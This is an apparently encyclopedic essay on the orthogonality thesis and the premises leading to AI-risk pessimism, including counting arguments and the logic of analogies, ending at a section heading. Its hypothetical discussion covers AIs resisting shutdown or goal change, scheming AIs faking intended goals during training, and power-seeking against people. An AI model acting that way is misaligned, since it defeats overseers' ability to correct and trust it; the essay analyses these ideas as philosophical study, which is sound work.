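# The orthogonality thesis and the analogies used to test its pessimistic conclusion

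## The orthogonality thesis and the conclusion drawn from it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A mind far more intelligent than any human's could therefore devote itself to something people would find pointless or appalling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), though Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had argued along similar lines a few years earlier. With some further premises, the thesis leads to the pessimistic conclusion that a superintelligent AI will probably have goals ruinous for people unless its makers succeed in giving it better ones. Many people find this hard to believe and answer that mothers look after their babies, and people feed dogs they could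 easily kill, so why expect a superior intelligence to be cruel? Whether such analogies work depends on exactly what the thesis claims and how much of the pessimistic conclusion follows from it alone.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Someone who works out an excellent way to poison a reservoir has shown intelligence in this sense. An agent here is anything that acts towards goals, whether a person, an animal or a program. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal, as a student may want a degree only for the salary. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong offers a rough test for whether a system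 has a particular goal. If it starts from very different positions and still ends up making ice cream, ice cream is among its goals.

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean instrumental reasoning far beyond any human's. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it by breadth instead, as an intellect that greatly outdoes humans in virtually every domain of interest. For most purposes, both definitions describe an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field, but one well-known objection to the pessimistic argument relies on the difference between them.

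The thesis itself is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The picture is of a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, and a possible agent at nearly every point. Goals have no natural order, so the graph is only a picture. What matters is the pairing, which one can write as

∀* (i, g) ∃ a : I(a) = i and G(a) = g

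where ∀* means "for almost every", i is a level of intelligence, g is a final goal, and I(a) and G(a) are the intelligence and the goal of a possible agent a. One agent per pair is enough, however odd its construction and however unlikely anyone is to build it. This is the possibility version of the thesis.

The word "almost" covers several exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complex goal, because storing and applying the goal takes memory and processing. Some goals also undermine themselves. For example, a clever mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay clever for long. Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, grants that the thesis "taken literally, is false", and he adds another exception for goals so long that an agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down, or twenty years to consult them. He excludes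 goals of unmanageable complexity and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and defends the thesis for all other goals. These exclusions look harmless, since none of them rules out a brilliant agent with a trivial or monstrous goal of ordinary complexity.

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible in all the space and time its actions can reach. Bostrom also mentions an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever. He thinks these goals may seem too silly for an intelligent being because every highly intelligent mind we have met was human, and human minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill seem very different, yet you might not be able to tell their brains apart. An alien would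 have evolved, so one could expect it to care about things like food, injury or its young, but an AI need not care about any of these. Bostrom adds that an AI with a goal like paperclips would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is an engineering claim separate from the thesis, and he made it before developers began training systems on enormous quantities of human writing.

### Why such minds seem possible

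One source of support for the thesis is David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every fact, including every moral fact, and remain unmoved. Hume's theory is contested, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. First, some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them. Second, high intelligence might not bring those beliefs with it. Third, someone might build a system so alien that it had no beliefs or desires in the human sense but still steered events towards a goal with great skill. The thesis is only about what is possible, so bare possibilities are enough to support it. However, the first assumes that a very intelligent agent could have overriding desires with any content, which is close to what is in dispute.

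Bostrom also defends the thesis against objections based on richer ideas of reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is what Bostrom means by "intelligence" here. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a superb planner might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

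In a way, this settles the question by definition, but Bostrom chose the definition because it tracks what a powerful system would do. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment (the attempt to give AI systems goals that people would endorse), makes the same point. It argues that whether anyone calls an agent "intelligent" makes no practical difference if the agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star.

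Armstrong's defence is longer and has three steps, starting with agents that exist only in theory. Any goal whose achievement can be measured can be turned into a reward signal. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, pursues whatever reward signal it is given as well as any agent could, up to a finite constant. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent with AIXI's powers designing a less powerful machine that could run in our universe and serve the same goal. If the designer could succeed, the machine is possible, even though the designer is not. Someone who denies the thesis must name a goal G and claim that this designer would fail. They must also claim that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every motive to build an efficient system with goal G would fail, that no training or evolution could produce one, and that a rich human society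 that badly wanted G could not pursue it effectively. Armstrong finds the last claim contrary to everything we know about human nature, which seems fair, since people have organised themselves around stranger goals than making paperclips.

He next argues that people could build such agents, if they can build human-level AI at all. A program with an explicit utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, will pursue whatever goal its programmers write into it. Neural networks and evolved programs have no explicit place to write a goal, so he makes other arguments for them. If any human being has ever had a certain goal, then an AI modelled on a human mind could have it, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Human instrumental goals vary even more. Many people would put all their ingenuity into filing papers or walking dogs if someone held a gun to their head.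 The gunman and the victim could be combined in one system, with a simple monitor that measures progress towards G and punishes failure, and a capable part that wants above all to avoid punishment. Even if the system as a whole doesn't "really" want G, it would be just as dangerous to anyone in its way.

The thesis is harder to defend for superintelligences, because the process that produces them, perhaps repeated self-improvement or design by a committee of lesser AIs, might narrow the range of goals they can have. Armstrong considers two rival claims. Convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds tend towards the same final goals. His paper uses a strict version, in which every superintelligence that humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the milder claim that large categories of goals would be out of reach. He argues that a designer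 with goal G who suspected the AI's goals might drift would try to prevent it, since the drift would thwart G. Convergence, he argues, requires nearly every such designer to fail even when forewarned. He also asks why designers who miss their target should all miss in the same direction.

Another argument for the thesis uses oracles, superintelligences that answer questions about the world accurately. If a human-level AI with goal G asked an oracle what each of its options would lead to, and then took the one that served G best, the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore deny that oracles are possible. The argument's weak point is that the human-level AI has to ask the right questions and understand answers from something much cleverer than itself. Armstrong admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness than against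 convergence, and that they do not prove the thesis for agents we could build. They also do not rule out a looser kind of convergence, a tendency with many exceptions.

### Versions of the thesis

That last gap is where much of the confusion about orthogonality comes from. The arguments so far support the possibility version. But "orthogonal" has a statistical ring to it, something like "uncorrelated", and a reader can easily hear a stronger claim, the likelihood version: intelligence tells us little about which goals the minds we actually build will have. If P is probability among those minds, this comes to

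P(g | i) ≈ P(g)

Showing that a combination of intelligence and goals is possible doesn't show that it is likely. A locksmith could cut a key in any of millions of patterns, including useless ones, but nearly every key people carry opens a door. Some of the literature makes possibility easy to confuse with likelihood. Armstrong first states his thesis in terms of what "can exist", and then offers a supposedly weaker one, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on final goals. He seems to mean that few combinations are impossible, but the sentence can just as naturally be read as a claim about odds.

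Even the likelihood version of the thesis doesn't justify pessimism. Under this version, more and less intelligent systems are equally likely to have good goals, but that likelihood could be high or low. If developers gave good goals to 99 of every 100 systems, regardless of intelligence, this version would be true and there would be little reason for pessimism.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that the two evolved together in living things, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is plausible for evolved minds, and it bears on which goals we should expect from a mind with a given history. But it would count against the possibility version of the thesis only if it showed that intelligence could not arise any other way.

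An AI's environment may also affect which goals are compatible with its intelligence. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong thesis, on which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any environment, from a weak one, on which almost any pairing is compatible in some environment or other. They use game theory to argue that the strong thesis is false. Suppose an AI wants Alice to play Nice and promises to reward her if she does. Once she has played Nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, so Alice expects it to break its promise and plays Mean. If the AI could visibly rewrite its own goals so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would trust it, which would serve its original goal better. High enough intelligence may therefore lead an AI to change its final goals,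 provided that others can at least partly observe those goals and that the AI cares how they treat it.

Miller and colleagues expect an AI that faces a few powerful rivals to do some editing of this kind. They expect AIs in fierce competition to replace nearly all their original goals with ones that are similar to one another and suited to survival and bargaining. An AI far stronger than everyone around it has no reason to edit its goals, so they say the full thesis applies to it. Unfortunately, people would also have the least leverage over such an AI.

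Arbital uses "weak" and "strong" differently, for a claim about difficulty. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would do the necessary research, plan ahead and remember to eat, and we would meet no special intellectual obstacle to making a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions about which policies yield the most paperclips, and should be able to answer them at least as well as someone working for pay. The weak form is that such an agent exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The strong form adds that it need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own strangeness. Some goals are impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but any agent would fail at those because of the goal itself. If the strong form is right,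 we cannot rely on odd goals to keep the agents that hold them weak.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects in the comments on that article that 99 per cent confidence in this is far too high. Perhaps only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on and retrains itself, such as goals about its own sensory inputs, because retraining may not be able to supervise any others adequately. That would make the strong form of the thesis false. It would also be bad news, because the goals that can't stay stable might include the human-friendly ones. Christiano thinks this is more likely to happen to human values than to the goal of making paperclips. People who hope that orthogonality is false tend to assume that its being false would benefit us.

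### From a possible mind to a probable disaster

The argument to the pessimistic conclusion needs at least four premises.

1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (orthogonality).
2. Under most final goals, a sufficiently intelligent agent has reason to preserve itself, protect its goal and gather resources (instrumental convergence).
3. People will find it hard to give a superintelligent AI the goal they intend, and likely misses will be bad enough to ruin them.
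4. Such an AI will have enough power to get its way against human resistance.

The first premise, the orthogonality thesis, establishes less than its fame suggests. Arbital draws two practical lessons from it: that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that an AI built badly will not decide to be nice on its own. The premise therefore supports optimism as much as pessimism, though it does remove the reassurance that a mind clever enough to be dangerous would for that reason be good. Bostrom states in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans.

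Premise 2 is Bostrom's companion thesis, which builds on work by Stephen Omohundro. An agent can do more for its goal if it isn't switched off, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal. In Arbital's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would commit murder. Higher intelligence, better technology and more raw material help with almost any goal. Even a modest goal doesn't guarantee safety. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep spending resources on checking that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

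Bostrom qualifies this more than his readers sometimes do. More intelligence is not always worth the resources it takes. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives late among equals may find no resources left to take, and Bostrom says rivals complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody yet fully understands. He also warns against mistaking cooperation for goodwill. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi may work with people for as long as this yields more digits, and turn on them as soon as it expects to get more by destroying them.

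*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a modest conclusion from the first two premises together. If agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, then nobody should be extremely confident, before releasing a new AI, that it won't. This is much weaker than expecting that it will, because predicting what an AI will do requires knowing which of the possible goals training will produce.

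The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future), lists the usual reasons for it before criticising them. Goals that are both useful and safe seem hard to find, while goals that are useful for a while but ruinous later seem easy to find. For example, an AI whose only aim was to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had the influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harmed everyone else. Also, nobody knows how to give a powerful system any specific goal.

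Grace's replies concern the size of the error. She argues that a range of values is acceptable, because people differ in their values and even one person might reach different values depending on how a long period of reflection went. A future shaped by an AI whose goals fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one controlled by other humans. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, might produce a future that repeats one splendid moment forever. Grace answers that a face is fragile in the same way, since it no longer looks like a face without a nose. A person writing a list of features from memory might omit one entirely, but programs that learn faces from photographs do not leave out the nose.

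This is a good answer to the fragility argument as Yudkowsky framed it, but it applies to goals only if a system comes to want what it has learned to recognise. Grace herself notes an exception for an AI that understood its situation during training. Such an AI might pretend to have the intended goal while having quite a different one, and the error could then be of any size.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the evidence for the pessimistic conclusion. Researchers do know of cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which the goal a system has learned differs from the intended one in new surroundings. In a typical case, an agent collects keys and ignores the chests they open. None of the known examples comes close to the degree of failure that a catastrophe would require, and many involve very simple systems. This counts against treating the existing examples as a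 preview of disaster. The paper adds that any current language model could explain why ignoring the chests is a mistake. This is weaker evidence, because explaining what somebody meant is a skill, and it is disputed whether a skill brings the matching aim with it.

Grace's outline gives a fast and a slow version of premise 4. Either superhuman AI quickly gains overwhelming abilities in technology and strategy, or it gradually gains power and resources because it is better than people at acquiring them. Neither version follows from any claim about AI's goals.

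Her outline also includes the premise, which short versions of the argument tend to skip, that superhuman systems will be goal-directed in a demanding sense. An agent that consistently maximises some score over all outcomes has a use for nearly every resource within reach, whereas a thermostat only pushes towards a set temperature. Grace imagines AI systems between these extremes, which draw up strategies to make Walmart profitable but never consider using nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers didn't give them that pattern of behaviour. If customers dislike nasty side effects, commercial pressure may favour such systems, in which case premise 2 would be much weaker.

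The probability of disaster by this route is p₁ × p₂ × p₃, where p₁ is the probability that superhuman systems are goal-directed in the demanding sense, p₂ is the probability that their goals are ruinous if they are goal-directed in that sense, and p₃ is the probability that they prevail if both conditions hold. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 0.2. The orthogonality thesis doesn't determine any of these probabilities, but it rules out setting p₂ to zero merely because the systems are very intelligent.

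### The counting argument

Some pessimists seem to arrive at a high p₂ by counting. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives a simple version of the reasoning. A superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. Unless we have a good reason to think that training strongly selects for those goals, the AI will probably end up with others.

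SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds this pattern throughout Yudkowsky's work. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky observed that a generalisation about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. In 2013 he warned that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges reads this wording as a comparison of the sizes of sets.

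Nora Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the form of the reasoning, though their immediate target is narrower than the pessimistic conclusion. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had asked in a report whether training might produce schemers, AIs that behave well for now to gain power later. Schemers can have many different ultimate goals, while a non-schemer's motives must be benign, so there seem to be more ways to be a schemer.

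Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument. A large neural network could fit its training examples in many ways, and far more of these would give rubbish on new examples than would give sensible answers. If we judge by counting, trained networks should nearly always overfit, meaning they learn the examples but miss the pattern. In practice, they rarely overfit this badly. If an argument with the same structure and better premises makes a false prediction, the structure is unsound. Belrose and Pope trace the fault to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility equal probability when one has no reason to favour any of them. Philosophers have long known that this rule leads to absurd results, because the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities.

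The mathematical point is short. If B is the set of bad goals and Ω the set of all goals, the fraction |B| / |Ω| equals the probability of a bad goal only when every goal is equally likely. In general

P(B) = Σ P(g), summed over the goals g in B

and everything depends on the weights P(g), which training determines. A tiny set can carry nearly all the weight. Nobody cuts keys at random. Gyges adds that we know what a random draw from the space of networks looks like, since an untrained network is one, and it outputs noise or nothing. Developers start from human data and from earlier systems, and search outwards from there. He compares the counting argument with the creationist calculation that a protein could never assemble by chance, which leaves out selection.

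The counting argument therefore fails as a way to estimate a probability. But the parallel with overfitting has a limit. Networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding designs and methods that do, and they could detect failures by testing on fresh examples. A wrong goal might not show up in tests if the system behaves well whenever anyone is watching. A weaker form of the counting argument also survives the criticism. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training, so that behaviour does not show which goal a system has. This holds even if the goals are not equally likely. It is a reason for concern and for distrusting anyone who is very sure either way.

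Gyges goes further and holds that the counting intuition is, and always has been, the core of Yudkowsky and his colleagues' case. This seems too strong as a description of the written arguments. Arbital, which he quotes on the enormous space of possible minds, concedes that a doubter should take the size of that space to support at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis, and the reasons in Grace's outline are largely about how people specify and train goals. Gyges's description is a better fit for the claim "vanishingly unlikely". It is hard to see what could justify so extreme a phrase except a count or the analogy with evolution by natural selection, which *unfalsifiable stories of doom* identifies as the support that Yudkowsky and Soares offer.

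### One word in two senses?

Vincent Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They accept the argument's main premises but deny that the conclusion follows from them. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill in pursuing a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

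Müller and Cannon consider whether a single sense of intelligence could support both claims. If that sense is general intelligence, an intellect that far exceeds ours should be able to reflect on its goals, rank them and sometimes give them up on ethical grounds, as humans do. They conclude that orthogonality would then need substantial new arguments. If the sense is instrumental intelligence, an AI could be like a chess program, which optimises its moves on 64 squares and has no information about anything else. To become dangerous, the program would have to consider the world outside the game and recognise that it could win by seizing more computers or killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon count this ability to move between narrower and wider frames as a mark of general intelligence, and they see no reason why an AI that has it would not also ask whether winning matters.

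Müller and Cannon's example is a vastly improved AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. The pessimists accept that it could work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't accept that it could think "some things are more important than me winning at Go". This distinction seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who also co-wrote the paper on AIs that rewrite their goals, replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. He also considers possibilities that Müller and Cannon raise about a superintelligence with a bad goal. He argues that a system unable to reflect on its goals would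 not meet the definition of superintelligence, and that an AI could not revise its goals and fail to act on the new ones, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts towards. He is unsure whether a superintelligence might be able to reflect on its goals but never do so, and suspects that the answer depends on the design.

Häggström defends the remaining possibility, that the AI would reflect and keep its goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its current standard is how many paperclips each would lead to. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions that involve bargaining. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in sight unless it switches to preserving ecosystems, and offer 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would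 then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

He distinguishes between a thought the Go program can consider and one it will come to accept, either of which could be called accessible. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. But greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, and if "negative utility" means fewer games won, the statement is false for the Go program. If it means more suffering in the world, the program can accept the statement without caring about the suffering.

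Häggström has the stronger argument on the charge of equivocation. The premise about losing control requires a system that can outplan people in every field that matters, including psychology and politics, but the system need not be motivated by ethics. It could predict what a moral philosopher would conclude without being moved by the conclusion. When the 2014 definition refers to all domains of interest, it means performance in those domains.

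Müller and Cannon can still observe that the only general intelligences anyone has met do sometimes revise their deepest aims. Häggström attributes this to humans being confused about what they want, which his imagined AI would not be. That explanation is a guess, and it presupposes an agent with one stable and explicit final goal. A system more like Grace's half-agents might have a tangle of tendencies and no fixed standard for judging between them. Such a system could well change as it reflected, though it is hard to say in which direction. Häggström himself concedes that his argument is a bit circular on this point, because a stable paperclip goal might be impossible if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would both discover and obey. He doubts that such truths exist, but he gives the idea some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk without bringing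 it to zero.

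## Why an analogy that ends well does not refute the thesis

People who doubt the pessimistic conclusion often cite cases in which the more intelligent or more powerful party treats the weaker one well, such as the mother and her baby. Pessimists similarly cite cases in which the weaker party suffers, which are also easy to find. What either kind of case can prove depends on how arguments from analogy work and on which version of the orthogonality thesis is in dispute.

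### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts with similarities between a familiar case, the source, and an unfamiliar one, the target. It concludes that some further feature of the source is also true of the target, or at least might be. Paul Bartha, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), sets this out in a two-column table that he takes from Mary Hesse, who studied analogy in science in the 1960s. In one of his examples, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that it was reasonable to suppose that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

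Here is an invented example in the same form, which compares a doctor and a patient with a superintelligent AI and people.

| | Source: doctor and patient | Target: AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | The doctor knows far more medicine than the patient | The AI knows far more than people about nearly everything |
| Known similarity | The patient cannot check most of the advice | People cannot check most of the advice |
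| Known difference | A regulator can end the doctor's career | Perhaps nobody can restrain the AI |
| Known difference | The doctor has been ill and afraid | The AI has not |
| Inferred feature | The doctor treats the patient well | The AI will treat people well |

The relations across each row, which Hesse called horizontal, are the similarities and differences between source and target. The vertical relations, within a column, connect the doctor's circumstances with how she treats her patients. Arguments about analogies tend to be about the horizontal relations. One person adds a similarity, another adds a difference, and whoever has the longer list seems to be winning.

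John Stuart Mill defended something close to this. He thought that if two things we know well agree in nine properties out of ten, the probability that they agree in another is 0.9. But nobody can say how many properties a thing has, so anyone can lengthen the list at will, for example by adding that the doctor and the AI can both speak English and that neither is a giraffe. Many similarities are also irrelevant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Peter Achinstein pointed out that being the same colour, among swans, works logically in the same way as being the same length, among line segments. Yet the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

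A similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, which made it less like Antarctica but more likely to have life, because cold makes life harder. Someone who only counted similarities would wrongly conclude that life is more likely on Mars today.

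Hesse's remedy was to require a causal connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature the arguer wants to carry over. Bartha turns this into two conditions. "Prior association" requires a clear connection in the source between the similarities and the outcome. "Potential for generalisation" requires reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, explains that the connection need not be causal and may, for instance, be statistical. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path. He knew of no causal link between these and the fluid's attraction to metal points, but so many similarities made it reasonable to guess that lightning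 would be attracted too, and he called for an experiment to test this.

The doctor analogy does badly on both conditions. Doctors presumably treat patients well because of sympathy, professional pride, fees and the fear of losing their licence. Superior knowledge enables a doctor to help patients, but it would also enable her to harm them. So the similarities in the table do not explain the good treatment, and its causes belong in the rows where the columns differ. An optimist could repair the argument by showing that training gives AI systems something that works as sympathy does in doctors. That would be worth knowing, but the evidence would then be about training, and the analogy would add little to it. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post that invites readers to contribute analogies and objections to them, makes the general point that anyone who identifies the property responsible for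 a conclusion can usually argue from it directly.

Bartha agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and he doesn't claim that his conditions form a logic of analogy. He imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting an analogy to a polite but moderately sceptical critic. The critic uses the conditions to decide what to ask, and the answers depend on facts about the cases.

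### Why one kind agent contradicts nothing

Even if an analogy passes all of these tests and gives us a well-understood case of a highly intelligent agent that is reliably kind, it would not refute the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis. Kindness is one of the goals the thesis covers, so it allows for agents that are both brilliant and kind. Similarly, a tall man with blue eyes doesn't refute the claim that tall people can have eyes of any colour. Refuting that claim would take a reason why no tall person could have eyes of a particular colour, such as green.

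In symbols, the favourable case establishes

∃a : a is clever and a is kind

while its opponents need only

∃b : b is clever and b is indifferent

where an indifferent agent is one that gives people's welfare no weight among its final goals. Both statements can be true together. A refutation would have to rule out the second one and show that no possible agent is both clever and indifferent.

Some philosophers have tried to show something of this kind. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), which argues that every agent must accept a "Principle of Generic Consistency" and respect the rights of all other agents to freedom and well-being. The computer scientist András Kornai took this as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. Others have argued that certain moralities are attractors, towards which any AI that meets some mild conditions will drift. Claims like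 these could refute the thesis if they were true, because they are about all agents of a certain kind. But Gewirth's argument would have to show that the principle motivates every sufficiently good planner. Showing that an indifferent agent is inconsistent would not be enough, because people plan very well despite inconsistencies in their principles. A story about a kind doctor does not help to show that every such planner would be motivated by the principle.

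Even a great many favourable cases would not refute the thesis. If clever minds of very different origins and designs had all been kind, that would be some evidence of a law connecting intelligence and kindness, but some clever people have done appalling things. An optimist who wants a strict law must therefore suppose that it takes effect at some level of intelligence above the human range, where there are no cases to cite on either side.

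An unfavourable case has a different logical role, because the possibility version is a claim about what can exist, and a single example can prove such a claim. One clever and indifferent agent shows that cleverness and indifference can go together at that level of intelligence. Armstrong notes that it is always possible to make an agent stupider, so the example also covers lower levels, but it doesn't cover higher ones. It also covers only the goal that the agent has, so a clever poisoner doesn't prove that there could be a clever paperclip maximiser.

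Pessimists sometimes overlook that this asymmetry favours them only while the argument is about possibility. Finding one poisoner in a city of a million people proves that poisoners are possible, but it doesn't show whether the city has one or a hundred thousand. The pessimistic conclusion is about how likely a bad outcome is.

### When favourable cases can count

An optimist can accept everything so far and reply that the pessimistic conclusion is that a superintelligent AI will *probably* have ruinous goals, not just that it could, and that ordinary cases can be evidence about what is probable. This is a good reply, and the best one available to anyone who argues from favourable cases. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* calls the thesis trivially true when it is only a claim about possibility, and adds that this version doesn't even show that an advanced AI will have goals.

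*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the related complaint that Armstrong argues only against the strict version of convergence. A critic of pessimism needs only a loose tendency toward convergence, and Armstrong's remarks about practice are compatible with one. He expects a particular team to build the first AIs, using particular methods that will probably aim at a narrow range of possible goals. For such a team, he thinks the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to supply good goals. A critic can take that warning seriously and still think a good outcome is likely.

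On this reading, a favourable case counts as evidence for optimism if it is more likely when the optimist is right than when the optimist is wrong. It no longer has to prove that clever and indifferent agents are impossible. Whether it meets the lower standard depends on its relevance and on how it was chosen.

The effect of choosing can be calculated, although every number in the following example is invented. Let H be the hypothesis that intelligence tends to bring benevolence, and start with a probability of 50 per cent for H. If H is true, a case involving a more intelligent party and a weaker one turns out favourably 80 per cent of the time. If there is no link between intelligence and benevolence, it does so 40 per cent of the time. Now draw one case at random and suppose that it is favourable. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

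P(H | random favourable case) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

The probability has risen from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, which is a respectable amount for a single observation.

Now suppose that an optimist looks through ten independent cases and tells us about a favourable one, and that we know they would have done so whenever there was one to find. All we learn is that at least one case in ten was favourable. If H is true, the probability of that is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, which is almost exactly 1. If there is no link, it is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.994. Therefore

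P(H | picked favourable case) ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.994) ≈ 0.502

and the probability has risen from 50 per cent to about 50.2 per cent. The case may be the very same one as before, with the same kindness in it. It has lost nearly all its force because the optimist was almost certain to find something like it whether or not H was true.

Picking also weakens unfavourable cases as evidence. With the same invented numbers, an unfavourable case drawn at random would lower the probability of H from 50 to 25 per cent, but one that a pessimist picked from ten would lower it only to about 47 per cent. That change is slightly larger than the one from the optimist's picked case because, if H were true, the pessimist would have about a one in ten chance of finding no unfavourable case among the ten.

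If someone reported all ten cases, each favourable case would double the odds on H and each unfavourable case would divide them by three. Eight favourable cases out of ten would raise the probability of H to about 97 per cent. Six out of ten would lower it to about 44 per cent, even though most cases ended well. An audience that heard only about those six would conclude instead that H had become more likely.

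Cases must be relevant as well as fairly selected. Suppose that some attachment unconnected with intelligence makes a certain kind of case turn out well 95 per cent of the time, whether or not H is true. A favourable case of that kind leaves the probability of H unchanged at 50 per cent, even if it was selected fairly. This example puts Bartha's prior association into numbers, because the outcome is evidence of a link with intelligence only if such a link would have made the outcome more likely. The assumption that cases are independent also matters, since ten breeds of dog do not count as ten cases if people treat them all well for the same reason.

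The pessimistic conclusion also depends on more than whether H is true. Even if H is improbable, an AI could get good goals from its developers, and a tendency among humans and animals might not extend to machines. A favourable case that supports H therefore counts against the pessimistic conclusion less than it supports H. How much less depends on how far the AI resembles the source in whatever produced the benevolence.

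A subtler difficulty is that people already know most of the cases cited. Anyone with a view about AI already knew that parents care for children, and if that knowledge went into their starting probability, hearing it again shouldn't change their estimate. Bartha discusses this as a general problem for the idea that analogies confirm hypotheses, and he describes some ways around it. One is that an analogy may help to set the starting probability, though not a precise number, by showing that a hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously. A pharmacologist who noticed in the 1930s that a new compound made mice curl their tails, as morphine does, had good reason to test it as a painkiller, and it turned out to be one. Favourable cases seem best suited to this modest use. They can suggest something that might make a powerful AI benevolent, which researchers can then look for.

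### Pessimists choose their analogies too

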